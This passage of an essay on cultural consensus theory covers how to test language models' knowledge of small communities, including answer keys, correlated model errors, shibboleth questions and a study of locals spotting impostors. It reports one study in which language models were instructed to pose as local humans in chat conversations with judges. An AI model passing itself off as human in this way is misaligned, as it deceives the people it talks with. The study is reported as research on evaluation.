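Ross and Medin, in *Ethnography and Experiments*, used this method with Tzotzil Maya people in Zinacantán, in southern Mexico. Many men had left farming for jobs such as driving taxis, while women still gathered firewood and tended gardens, so Ross and Medin expected women to recall trees more readily. They asked 90 women and 40 men to name all the trees they knew. The answers passed the single-factor test comfortably, with a ratio of 6.0 and no negative loadings. Even so, women named more trees on average (9.7 against 8.5), and all eight people who named the white sapote were women. Men also agreed with each other more than with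 women, after allowing for the shared factor.

The high ratio is less impressive than it looks, because Ross and Medin counted two people as agreeing about a tree if neither mentioned it. People named 71 kinds of tree, so two people who each listed nine, with none in common, would still agree on 53 of the 71, or 75%. Ross and Medin acknowledge that agreement falls dramatically when they count only the trees that both people named. The men's residual agreement also came largely from trees they didn't list. This agreement is good evidence that men and women think of different trees, but weaker evidence that they differ in what they know, since a man may recognise a white sapote without thinking to list it.

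To use residual agreement in this way, a researcher has to guess which groups to compare. Newer models look for the groups themselves. Anders and Batchelder published one for true-false questions in 2012, and Anders and colleagues later extended the approach to ratings. These models assume that each person follows one of several keys. For ratings, the expected correlation between two people's answers is

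(first person's correlation with their own key) × (second person's correlation with their own key) × (correlation between the two keys)

If both people follow the same key, the last term is 1, which gives the ordinary single-factor model. Three distinct keys should produce three large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop, and Anders and colleagues found this pattern in simulated answers from three groups of 15 people. The researcher chooses a number of keys, fits the model, and checks whether answers simulated from it have eigenvalues similar to those of the real answers. The handbook chapter *Cultural Consensus Theory* (2018) notes that free software is available for fitting such models.

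These models still assign each person to a single key, but someone who grew up in the north of an island and married into a family in the south may know both sets of names and use whichever suits the listener. Recovering more keys also takes more people. If nine people with an average competence of .7 are enough to recover one key, two unrelated keys need about eighteen people, who may be hard to find in a small village.

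### Whether culture has to be shared

Aunger mainly objects to the theory behind the method. Romney and colleagues treat culture as a pool of shared knowledge, so they look for what people have in common and attribute most of the remaining differences to ignorance or error. Aunger thinks this view of culture is wrong, and uses beliefs about hot and cold as an example. These beliefs fail the test for a shared set of answers, even though people almost certainly learned them from one another. The beliefs go back to Hippocrates's theory of bodily humors, and the people of a whole town are unlikely to have invented the same odd system independently.

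People can also agree without a shared tradition. Aunger cites a study by Boster and Weller in which Americans classified foods as hot or cold. Americans have no tradition of doing this, yet they were as consistent as members of a group that does. They apparently went by each food's spiciness and serving temperature. Aunger would call a belief cultural if people learned it from others, regardless of how many hold it, and would have anthropologists study how beliefs spread and vary within a group.

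Aunger also tried the method on field interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest of central Africa about which foods they avoided. The consensus key changed significantly each time Aunger repeated the analysis on a different part of the data, for example leaving out the youngest people or using only some of the questions. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group gave keys that varied nearly as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Aunger could also fairly easily construct a sample that failed the test altogether.

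Aunger admits that dividing and recoding the data like this breaks with normal practice, and anyone who tries enough samples will probably find one that fails. The article also summarises the results and doesn't give the number of answers that changed. The finding is still worrying, because a researcher in a small community usually has only one sample and can't see what another would have shown.

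The method doesn't simply assume that everyone agrees, because it can reject consensus, as it did for hot and cold remedies in Guatemala. I think this answers Aunger's charge of circularity but doesn't solve the problem of unstable answer keys.

 

The dispute over the word "culture" matters less for testing a language model than it does for anthropology. Beliefs about hot and cold may be cultural, but they can't supply an answer key if people disagree about them. The American example is more relevant because it shows that people can reach a consensus by common sense, in which case outsiders could reach the same answers. To partly remedy an unstable key, the test-maker can recalculate it many times, leaving out a few people each time, and drop any question whose answer keeps changing.

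### Benchmarks that assume agreement

Makers of AI benchmarks often assume that members of a community agree. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and identified six recurring faults, including treating countries as cultures. For instance, SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as representing "Middle Eastern culture".

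Another fault is ignoring disagreement within a group. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms drawn partly from Reddit, records people's differing reasons for their judgments but treats the most common judgment as correct. The paper's table, which has 21 rows despite the stated total of 20, marks six benchmarks for treating countries as cultures and six for assuming consensus. Only CDEval has both faults. The table also marks 16 benchmarks for a related problem, letting a few annotators represent a whole group.

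AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and say the sample isn't statistically representative, so these counts don't show how common the faults are in general. Because they assessed how the benchmarks were designed and did not reanalyse the annotators' answers, their criticism shows that designers assumed agreement, but not that people disagreed. A country can have a shared answer to some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

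The single-factor test could help show whether people in a country share one set of answers, provided that a benchmark put the same questions to enough people in each country and kept their individual answers. The test cannot be run on a benchmark that keeps only the majority answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording disagreements and allowing "plural ground truths", which in many cases would mean having several consensus keys. They also want community members to help decide which disagreements matter, which an analysis of eigenvalues cannot determine.

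### When a question has no agreed answer

A set of questions can pass the single-factor test even though people disagree about one of them. In Guatemala, 14 people called tonsillitis contagious and 10 did not, yet Romney and colleagues report a confidence above .9999 for every disease. That figure is valid only if tonsillitis has a shared answer and is no harder to classify than the other diseases. If competence averages .82, people should be right about 91% of the time, and ten or more of the 24 should be wrong about a given disease only about once in 50,000 times. The split is therefore much better evidence that tonsillitis was an unusual question than that the 14 people were right about it.

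A test-maker who finds a split like this should first check the wording. Two residents may give different names for "the beach by the church" because the island has two churches. If the question is clear, the test-maker should check whether the split follows a known difference between people, such as age or which end of the island they live on, and rerun the single-factor test within each group. If each group has its own answer key, the test-maker can keep both and name the group in each question, as in "What do people at the north end call this beach?" This doesn't settle which group's answers a model should follow when a user doesn't specify a group.

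Sometimes no grouping helps, as with the 12 people in Guatemala. The question then can't be used to test accuracy, because it has no single correct answer. Scoring against the majority answer on measles would penalise a model for giving the answer that 10 of the 23 people gave. The question may still be useful for checking whether a model's answers reflect the disagreement. A well-informed answer would be that people in that town were divided on whether measles needed cold medicine.

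Removing disputed questions makes the community look more uniform than it is. If a test-maker starts with 100 questions and drops 40 because residents disagreed, the final score covers only the local knowledge they agree on, and anyone publishing it should also report the 40 dropped questions.

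## Scoring a language model against a community's answers

A language model can take the same test about Benbecula's beaches as the residents. The tester can estimate the consensus key from the residents' answers alone and then mark the model against it. The tester can also use a joint fit, which adds the model's answers to the residents' table as extra rows and estimates everyone's competence together. In a small community, the two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether the residents or the model know more.

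### Marking a model against the members' key

With a key in hand, the tester can use the ordinary correction for guessing. Suppose a model answers 40 questions with four options each and gets 22 right, or 55%. Its competence is then

D = (4 × .55 − 1)/3 = .40

The model seems to know 40% of the answers and to have guessed the rest. However, 40 questions are a small sample of what the residents know, so the estimate is imprecise. The 55% score has a standard error of about 7.9 percentage points, and correcting for guessing multiplies this by 4/3, which gives D a standard error of about .10 and a 95% interval of roughly .19 to .61. Reducing the standard error to .05 would take about 175 questions, which is a lot for nine residents to answer.

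The formula makes D too low if the model sometimes answers "I don't know", because it subtracts for guesses that the model never made. If a model answers 16 of the 40 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 24, it scores 40%, which the formula turns into a D of .20. The tester can avoid this by subtracting a third of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and dividing by 40. This gives the model in the example a D of .40, and it gives the same result as the original formula for a model that answers every question.

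The correction also assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, which is doubtful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If models favor one wrong option that strongly, a model that doesn't know the answer will pick the right one less than a quarter of the time, and the correction will underrate it. The correction will overrate a model that picks the right option only because it sounds the most Hebridean.

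A model's D of .40 means little until the tester knows how people score on the same questions. Suppose the residents of Benbecula average .75. If people from South Uist, the next island, average .38, the model's score shows no more than a neighbour's general knowledge of the area. If they average .05, the score reflects knowledge that the neighbours lack. If the residents themselves averaged only .45, the model would be close to a typical resident.

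Outsiders from a neighbouring community make a better comparison than strangers from far away, because they can make the same informed guesses about Gaelic names and seaweed. They also see the same tempting wrong options, although people and models may not be equally likely to choose them. Since everyone answers the same 40 questions, the tester should compare the model with people question by question, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing two averages.

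The residents have an unfair advantage because their own answers helped to make the key. Suppose nine equally weighted residents answer a true-false question, and eight of them split four against four. The ninth resident's answer then decides the key, so it must match. The tester can remove this advantage by recalculating the key without each resident's answers before marking that resident. Mistakes in the key also lower the model's score. If two of the 40 entries are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would get 95%, for a D of .93.

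### Adding the model's answers to the table

A joint fit is attractive because it puts people and models on one scale in a single calculation. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used one in *Carefully Considering Culture* to compare models with national populations, but a joint fit can give badly wrong results in a small community.

Suppose 30 community members answer a questionnaire, and a tester adds 60 outputs by running ten models under six prompts each. On average, two members' answers correlate at .25, two outputs at .8, and a member and an output at .1. These numbers are invented but plausible. When Romney and colleagues tested 41 Californian students on general knowledge, the students' answers correlated with each other at .30. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between .74 and .82, compared with a typical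 .1 to .3 among human forecasters. The forecasting figures are only a rough guide because they compare errors rather than answers.

The correlation between two respondents is the product of their competences. If the members are equally competent, each has a competence of .5, and the models' outputs, which correlate at .1 with the members' answers, have a competence of .1/.5, or .2. Judged by how much the members agree with each other, the outputs show much less knowledge than the members' answers do.

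Now put all 90 rows in one table. Let *a* be a member's loading on the first factor, *b* an output's loading and λ the eigenvalue. A respondent's loading depends on the sum of their correlations with everyone in the table, including themselves, with each correlation weighted by the other respondent's loading. This gives two equations:

(1 + 29 × .25)*a* + (60 × .1)*b* = λ*a*

(30 × .1)*a* + (1 + 59 × .8)*b* = λ*b*

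The equations simplify to 8.25*a* + 6*b* = λ*a* and 3*a* + 48.2*b* = λ*b*. The largest λ that satisfies both is about 48.6. This gives *a* = 6*b*/(48.6 − 8.25), or about .15*b*, so a member's loading is about 15% of a model output's.

On the usual scale, the members' loadings are about .13 and the outputs' are about .90. The joint fit therefore reverses the ranking. It also changes the answers, because the 30 members together have only 7% of the weight in the new "consensus".

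The table below shows what happens as the tester adds outputs.

| Rows in the table | Member's loading | Output's loading | First eigenvalue ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 members | .52 | – | 11.0 |
| 30 members, 1 output | .52 | .22 | 8.6 |
| 30 members, 10 outputs | .41 | .70 | 1.5 |
| 30 members, 60 outputs | .13 | .90 | 6.2 |

(The members' loading starts at .52, not .5, because this simple calculation includes each person's perfect correlation with themselves.)

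One model output in the table does little harm, and its loading of .22 is close to the correct .2. With ten outputs, the single-factor test fails, so the tester can see that the table contains two groups. With 60, the test passes again, at twice the usual threshold of three and with no negative loadings, because the models dominate the table and the members' answers look like those of poorly informed models.

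The result holds even if the outputs are less alike. If they correlated at only .45, a member's loading would still be just 30% of an output's, and the ratio would be 3.9. A larger community helps, but at these correlations it takes about 190 members to match the 60 outputs' influence on the first factor. With 1,000 members, the first factor mainly reflects the members' answers, and an output's loading is about half of a member's. A joint fit is therefore much safer for a national survey than for an island or a small online forum, which may not have 190 people willing to respond.

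### Sixty outputs are not sixty respondents

Including the same model several times also violates local independence. Answers from six prompts to one model violate it much more than answers from two sisters who learned from the same mother, because the same parameters produce all six.

According to Romney and colleagues, respondents who fit the assumption should give similar answers, but knowing which questions one person got wrong should barely help predict which ones another got wrong. A tester who already has the community members' answer key can check this by marking every output and correlating the errors.

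Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did much the same with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people as the answer key. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to .06, so question difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation.

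A formula from survey research converts this correlation into a number of independent respondents. If *k* respondents have errors that correlate at φ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. For nine models at .39, this is about 2.2. More models would add very little, because at that correlation the total can never exceed 2.6. Sixty outputs whose errors correlated at .8 would be worth 1.2.

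The main practical danger is that agreement between models is no longer good evidence that an answer is correct. In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 9% of those answers were wrong, whereas almost none would have been if the models had erred independently. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output made no real difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

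Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent respondents on the study's three sets of questions. These figures are probably too high, because Kohli drew each answer separately from the pooled human answers, which removes any tendency for particular people, such as members of one family, to make the same mistakes.

Weighting respondents by their estimated accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, a close relative of cultural consensus theory that estimates each respondent's error rates from the answers alone. It got 70.7% of the questions right, against 72.0% for a plain majority vote. When models share a mistake, a method that treats agreement as a sign of knowledge will give them more weight and underestimate the accuracy of the correct minority.

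Newer and better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The same weakness appeared in the Colombian law test, whose subject is much closer to local knowledge. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was correct, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

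The safest course is to treat each model as one respondent and leave its answers out of the key. Repeated outputs help show how much a model's score depends on the prompt, but they add no questions to the test. Sixty outputs on 40 questions give 2,400 answers, and treating these as independent would shrink the standard error of D from .10 to about .014. A small, meaningless gap between a model and the neighbours on South Uist could then look like a solid finding.

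### Ten countries and ten models

In one of the most thorough applications of consensus theory to language models so far, Pothugunta and Lalor used the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. They labelled five countries "single-culture" (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five "multi-culture" (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They based the labels on an index of the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, which ranges from .01 in Japan to .66 in Peru. This is a reasonable way to pick contrasting countries, but ethnic similarity doesn't guarantee that people agree about, say, corruption.

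The 146 questions cover 12 domains, such as religion, migration and trust. Ten models answered them under six prompts, which gave 60 rows per country. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS 120B, all released by 2025. Most prompts asked how someone from the country would answer. One told the model to simulate a "culturally appropriate" answer, and another told it to play a citizen responding to a survey. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero.

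They first fitted people and models together. Because the answers are ratings, they started from the correlation between each pair of respondents, and calculated competence as

competence = size of the respondent's loading ÷ 99th percentile of the sizes of all loadings

In this version of the calculation, loadings shrink as the table grows, so 100 identical respondents would each get a loading of .1 and 10,000 would each get .01. Dividing by a value near the top of the range makes tables of different sizes comparable.

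However, the result now measures how a respondent compares with the most typical people or models in the table, rather than the probability D. A group whose members all know 90% of the answers and a group whose members all know 40% would both score about 1. In the imaginary community with 60 outputs, the models would score about 1 and the members about .15.

The formula also ignores minus signs, so someone who consistently gives the opposite of the group's answers can score as highly competent. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a field study that used the same software, handles this better by reporting how many competence estimates fell outside the 0 to 1 range. It also analyzed urban and rural people separately.

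People scored higher than every model on Pothugunta and Lalor's measure in five domains: happiness and well-being, political participation, migration, social trust and social norms. In other domains, some models scored higher than people. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, came closest to the consensus on corruption and religion, while Llama 3 70B scored lowest in several domains. Pothugunta and Lalor rightly warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority and should not count as better cultural knowledge.

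They then analysed people and models separately, which is more informative. Each group gets its own consensus, and two measures compare the groups. *Consensus consistency* is the share of questions on which the two consensus ratings match after rounding to the nearest whole number. *Difference in variance* is the share of variance explained by the first factor among the models minus the same share among the people. A positive difference means the models agree with each other more than the people do.

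The following figures are averages over the five countries in each group.

| Domain | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Single-culture | .880 | +.121 |
| Corruption | Multi-culture | .800 | +.228 |
| Happiness and well-being | Single-culture | .360 | −.305 |
| Happiness and well-being | Multi-culture | .440 | −.031 |
| Science and technology | Single-culture | .480 | +.150 |
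| Science and technology | Multi-culture | .360 | +.202 |

Pothugunta and Lalor find a different pattern in each domain. On corruption, the consensus among the models' answers mostly matches the human consensus, but the models' answers vary less than people's, which the paper calls *consensus inflation*. On happiness in the single-culture countries, the models' answers mostly miss the human consensus and vary much more than people's, which it calls a *consensus gap*. On science and technology, the models' answers agree with each other but not with people's, which it calls a *heterogeneity gap*.

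The heterogeneity gap should be the main concern for anyone testing local knowledge. If ten models gave the same invented name for a beach, their agreement would seem like good evidence that the name was real to anyone who hadn't asked the residents.

The study also checked whether a few prompts or models were responsible for the results. The wording of the prompt mattered less than the domain and the type of country. Larger models generally agreed with each other more closely, while Qwen 7B and Phi-3, two of the smallest, often showed the weakest consensus. After correcting for the number of domains, the only statistically significant difference between the two groups of countries at the 5% level was in the variance on happiness.

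### What the three patterns measure

The happiness questions are an odd choice for studying a shared culture. They ask how often, in the past year, the respondent's family went without food, medicine, cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. A rich family and a poor one can correctly give different answers. Strong agreement in a wealthy country probably means that most families answered "never" to most questions. A model that misses this has misjudged living conditions, but it hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything that only members of the culture know.

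The scales also make domains hard to compare. The corruption questions run from 1 to 4, and averages on such a scale are usually near 2 or 3, so two unrelated averages will often round to the same number. The science questions run from 1 to 10, and the models can be one point off on every question and score zero. The difference in scales could therefore explain some of the gap between .88 and .48.

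Another problem is that Pothugunta and Lalor list only five questions for each of these three domains. Weller recommends at least twenty for reasonable estimates of competence (quoted in Lehigh University's *N of questions*). When researchers calculate correlations over only five questions, the first factor has to explain at least a quarter of the variance, however people answer. That inflates the apparent consensus among both people and models.

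A deeper problem with measuring consensus inflation is that people in the survey answered for themselves, while most of the prompts asked the models how someone from the country would answer. If 60% of Peruvians would choose 3, then 3 is always the best reply to that prompt, and sixty ideal outputs would all be 3. The difference in variance would then indicate large consensus inflation, even though the models had made no mistake. The models were also run at a temperature of zero, so they could not give different answers to the same prompt.

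The concern about lost variety may still be right. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used models to simulate individual respondents in two surveys and measured how well they covered the combinations of answers that real people gave. None of the models matched human coverage at any temperature tested. In the main settings, they all did worse than a simple method that drew each answer independently. These results are better evidence of flattening than the difference in variance, because they compare simulated individuals with real ones.

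Consensus consistency suits a test of local knowledge better, because it checks a model's answers against an answer key that comes only from people. The difference in variance is less relevant, since giving the same answer every time is not a fault when the question is where Stinky Bay is.

The study's results don't transfer directly to small communities. Its questions are mainly about values and experiences, its groups are whole countries, and the newest models it tested date from 2025. Pothugunta and Lalor leave subcultures to future work.

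### A panel of personas

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies the single-factor test to several versions of one model. Its method steers a model towards a country's moral preferences without retraining it. For each country, the model receives four persona prompts written from World Values Survey data, describing a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the population as a whole. Under each persona, the model chooses whom a car should spare in 310 imaginary crashes.

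To check these panels, Dao-Sy and colleagues treated the four personas for each of 20 countries as four informants. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Every panel passed the single-factor test, with a median ratio of about 23 for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. Two personas from the same country chose the same side about 95% of the time.

Dao-Sy and colleagues conclude that the four personas share one coherent consensus. That seems right, but the consensus may reflect the model rather than the country. The researchers tested this by giving the method the profile of another country, chosen at random. With the smaller model, the average distance from people's actual preferences was .356 with the right profile and .357 with the wrong one; with the larger model, it was .395 and .412. The right profile did better in only 11 of the 20 countries for the smaller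 model and 12 for the larger. In a separate check, the resulting preferences fitted the right countries no better than randomly assigned ones. The researchers acknowledge that the profiles are not faithful portraits of each country.

MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes another application of consensus theory, which maps the similarities among 170 countries according to language models.

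Swapping communities would be a useful check for local tests too. A tester could ask a model what people on Benbecula call each of 40 things, then ask what people on South Uist call them, and mark both sets of answers against Benbecula's key. If the two islands' keys differ on most questions but the model scores .40 both times, naming the island has made no difference to its score. The model may be repeating names it associates with the Hebrides in general, so its score is weak evidence that it knows which names people use on Benbecula.

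## Test questions that separate insiders from outsiders

The word "shibboleth" comes from chapter 12 of the Book of Judges. The Gileadites had defeated the tribe of Ephraim and seized the fords of the River Jordan, which the survivors needed to cross to get home. They made each man who came to the river say *shibboleth*, a Hebrew word for an ear of grain. Ephraimites pronounced it *sibboleth*, and the Gileadites killed everyone who said it that way.

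Sociolinguists now use "shibboleth" for any feature of speech that can reveal a person's social identity, often without the speaker noticing, according to *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies whether models that assess job candidates penalise such features.

A shibboleth question tests knowledge, which is easier to pass on than a pronunciation. The Gileadites told every fugitive which word to say, and their test still worked because hearing the word once didn't change how an Ephraimite spoke. But a question about a beach's nickname stops working on anyone who has heard the answer. This is a serious problem when testing language models, which are trained on far more text than any human outsider has read.

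### Why hard-to-fake knowledge signals membership

Members of a group often help each other, so outsiders can gain by posing as members. If people did favours for anyone with a particular tattoo, others would soon get the tattoo. So a sign of membership is useful only if it is hard to fake.

The ability to spot a fake accent may separate insiders from outsiders. Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*. Speakers of seven accents from the UK and Ireland, including those of Glasgow, Belfast and Essex, recorded sentences in their own accent and then imitated each other's. In the main test, 934 people from the two countries judged which recordings were fake. Listeners who spoke the accent themselves were right 65 to 76% of the time, compared with 57 to 66% for listeners who spoke none of the seven.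 Guessing would give 50%.

Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test with 2,033 people worldwide, most of them in the United States. Native listeners were right 64 to 71% of the time and the others 50 to 57%. The gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 13, probably in part because the outsiders now came from further away. People in the UK and Ireland who spoke none of the accents did slightly better than people in other English-speaking countries, although the ranges overlap. Testers who try a question only on outsiders from far away will therefore tend to overestimate how well it separates insiders from outsiders.

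Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow accounted for most of the insiders' advantage in the follow-up, while speakers of received pronunciation, the standard British accent, did no better than outsiders. The native groups were small (28 people from Belfast, for instance), but the result suggests that some communities may have few good shibboleths.

In-jokes show that knowledge can also be hard to fake. Flamson and Barrett's (2008) *encryption theory of humor* compares a joke to a coded message. The words have an ordinary meaning and a second one that listeners can work out only if they already have certain knowledge, called the key. Making the joke shows that the speaker has the key, and getting it shows that the listener does too. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) compares this to a digital signature, which verifies that a sender has some information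 without stating it. Much everyday joking works this way, though not all humor does. At two meetings on a collective farm in Brazil, for example, most of the jokes relied on knowing things about particular local people or organisations.

Someone who lacks the knowledge needed to get a joke may not notice that there was one. In Smaldino and colleagues' mathematical model, this can help the speaker when people have to work with whoever is around, because a person who misses the signal has no reason to dislike the speaker. Open signals do better when people can choose their partners from a large pool.

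Asking "What does this phrase mean here?" about an in-joke reveals to an outsider that the phrase has a hidden meaning. It is better to quote a remark and ask how members would take it, with the literal meaning among the options. The test should also include some remarks that members do take literally, so that a respondent can't pass by always choosing the non-literal meaning.

### How much a correct answer is worth

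Suppose that 90% of Benbecula's residents and 20% of outsiders can answer a question correctly. By Bayes' theorem, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the respondent is a resident by .9/.2, or 4.5. A wrong answer multiplies them by .1/.8, or .125.

With several questions, the tester multiplies these numbers together. This is valid only if the answers are independent within each group, meaning that residents who get one question right are no more likely to get another right, and the same is true of outsiders. Five correct answers then multiply the odds by 4.5⁵, or about 1,850.

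| Correct answers out of five | Odds of membership multiplied by | Share of residents with this score | Share of outsiders with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,845 | 59% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 51 | 33% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | .04 | 0.8% | 20% |

The odds that someone is a resident also depend on the share of residents among the people tested. If the tester begins with equal numbers of residents and outsiders, someone with five correct answers is almost certainly a resident. If only one person in 1,000 is a resident, the odds after five correct answers are still less than 2 to 1. Requiring a perfect score turns away 41% of residents. Accepting four or five correct answers is a better rule for most purposes, because it admits 92% of residents and fewer than 1% of outsiders.

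A correct answer gains more value from a lower outsider pass rate than from a higher insider pass rate. If only 10% of outsiders know the answer, the multiplier doubles to 9, but if every resident knows it, the multiplier rises only to 5. The insider pass rate matters more for wrong answers. If 99% of residents know something, one wrong answer is strong evidence that a person isn't from the island.

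Outsiders who guess at random on a four-option multiple-choice question are right 25% of the time, so a correct answer can multiply the odds that the respondent is a resident by at most 4, even if every resident knows the answer.

The accent test is much weaker than a good question about a place. If we take the middle of each range in the follow-up study, a correct judgment about one recording multiplies the odds that the listener is a native speaker by only about 1.25. Seven correct judgments in a row would provide as much evidence as one correct answer to the question about Benbecula.

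### Why the calculation fails for a model

The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose one outsider in five has read a web page that lists all five answers, and the rest know none of them. Each question still has an outsider pass rate of .2, so checking the questions one at a time won't reveal the problem. But a fifth of outsiders get all five right, compared with one in 3,125 if their answers were independent. Five correct answers therefore multiply the odds that someone is an insider by only .59/.2, or about 3. Even if only one outsider in 20 has read the page, and the others know just enough to bring each pass rate up to .2, the multiplier is about 12, far below the 1,850 expected under independence.

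Training data that covers a large part of the public web may well include the page. If it does, the model's five correct answers are evidence only that it learned from that one document.

Famous shibboleths make poor test questions because they are well documented. Anyone can look up *ciciri*, the word for chickpeas that Sicilians reputedly used to identify French soldiers in the 13th century. The name Stinky Bay might separate residents from tourists in a pub on Benbecula, but an online gazetteer lists it.

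The odds of membership are also the wrong thing to calculate for a model, because a model can't live on Benbecula. Its starting odds are zero, and zero multiplied by 1,850 is still zero. The model's answers can show only what it knows. The tester wants to find out whether it could also answer other questions about the island, and pass rates measured on people don't show this. If 20% of people on South Uist can answer a question, every model might get it right, or none might. The pass rates are still useful for choosing questions and for comparing a model's score with people's scores.

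### The Imitation Game

A conversation makes it harder to pass by memorising a list, because a member can make up new questions and follow up on vague answers. The sociologist Harry Collins, of Cardiff University, turned this kind of questioning into a research method after spending years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. Collins wasn't a practising physicist but became so familiar with their language and culture that he could essentially pass as one, according to Physics World's *spot the physicist*. Collins and a colleague, Robert Evans, call this ability *interactional expertise*. The fieldwork began in the mid-1990s and the term appeared in a paper of theirs in 2002, according to *Expertise revisited I* (2016).

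The Imitation Game adapts the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 for comparing people with computers. In the usual version, a judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, a real member and an outsider pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports an experiment in which judges couldn't tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour.

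A likely explanation is that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. They know that ripe tomatoes are red and what people say about sunsets, even though they see these things differently. Most people with normal colour vision have heard much less about being colour-blind, so they would probably find it harder to pretend to be colour-blind.

Passing the game therefore shows that someone has mastered a group's way of talking, whether or not they share its experiences or practical skills. A test of a language model's local knowledge needs to show only this. But Collins learned by spending years in conversation with physicists, while a model depends largely on what members of a group have written down, which may be very little for a small community.

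The result also depends on the judge. In *The imitation game*, Reisz (2017) describes questioning a man and a woman who was pretending to be a man, then confidently picking the woman as the man. The woman may have been convincing, or the questions may have been poor, and a single game can't show which. Researchers need many judges and a measure of how often those judges recognise real members.

Collins's fieldwork suggests another kind of question. In one account, Collins challenged readers who thought they had as much interactional expertise as he did to work out what he should say next. His next line was a question about the configuration of an interferometer, the instrument physicists use to detect gravitational waves. A tester could similarly show a model part of a conversation between residents and ask how it would continue. The answer would be hard to look up, but several continuations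 might be reasonable, so residents would have to judge them.

### A Turing test for localness

In *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025) tested whether judges could identify locals through text conversations. They recruited 230 people in one county in the American Midwest through a university mailing list, of whom 119 considered themselves local and 111 did not. In each conversation, a judge asked at least three questions and then decided whether the other party was local to the judge's city. The other party was a local, a non-local pretending to be local, or a language model instructed to pose as a local human. The models were Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and 2024. The software delayed their replies to imitate human typing.

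The table shows how often each kind of judge decided that the other party was local.

| Other party | Local judges | Non-local judges |
|---|---|---|
| Local person | 22 of 27 (81%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Non-local person | 10 of 18 (56%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Language model | 14 of 30 (47%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

Gao and colleagues conclude that people are good at recognising locals and poor at recognising non-locals. For the non-local judges, a simpler explanation is that they called almost every human local. A "local" verdict from them would multiply the odds that a person was local by .88/.87, or about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. A "local" verdict from a local judge multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which is some evidence, but far less than one good shibboleth question provides.

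The non-locals were also unusually hard to identify. They had lived in the area for more than four years on average, compared with 11 for the locals. Many of them would therefore have known the best restaurants and the way to the lake. The test compares people who feel local with residents who don't, and a tourist would probably have done much worse.

The local judges accepted the models about as often as they accepted non-local people. The difference of 9 percentage points is well within the margin of error of nearly 30 points in either direction. This doesn't establish that the models knew about as much as residents of four years' standing, and the non-local judges' results count against it. Those judges couldn't distinguish local people from non-locals, yet they accepted the models less than half as often as either group. They must have been reacting to something other than a lack of local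 knowledge, most likely that the models didn't seem human. Judges of both kinds identified 46 of the 60 models as machines, though they also mistook 37 of the 85 humans for machines.

The test therefore mixes a model's knowledge of the place with its ability to write like a person. It also doesn't isolate what the models learned in training, because the researchers included information about the place in their instructions to the models.

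The judges' reasons are more useful to a test writer than their verdicts. One judge noticed that a model planned to visit the farmers' market at 12:30, even though it closes at 1. Another rejected a model's plan for a rainy day because "No one would do the lake loop" in that weather. A third thought that the other party had looked up popular businesses and didn't know the "hidden gems". Local recommendations were the most common reason for accepting a model as local, but they are weak evidence because review sites are full of them.

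Judges who got the answer right usually combined several kinds of evidence, such as a person's knowledge of events and how long they had lived in the area. Those who got it wrong often relied on one sign. For example, one judge wrongly decided a person was not local because the person's English seemed non-native.

### Telling experts from novices by their speech

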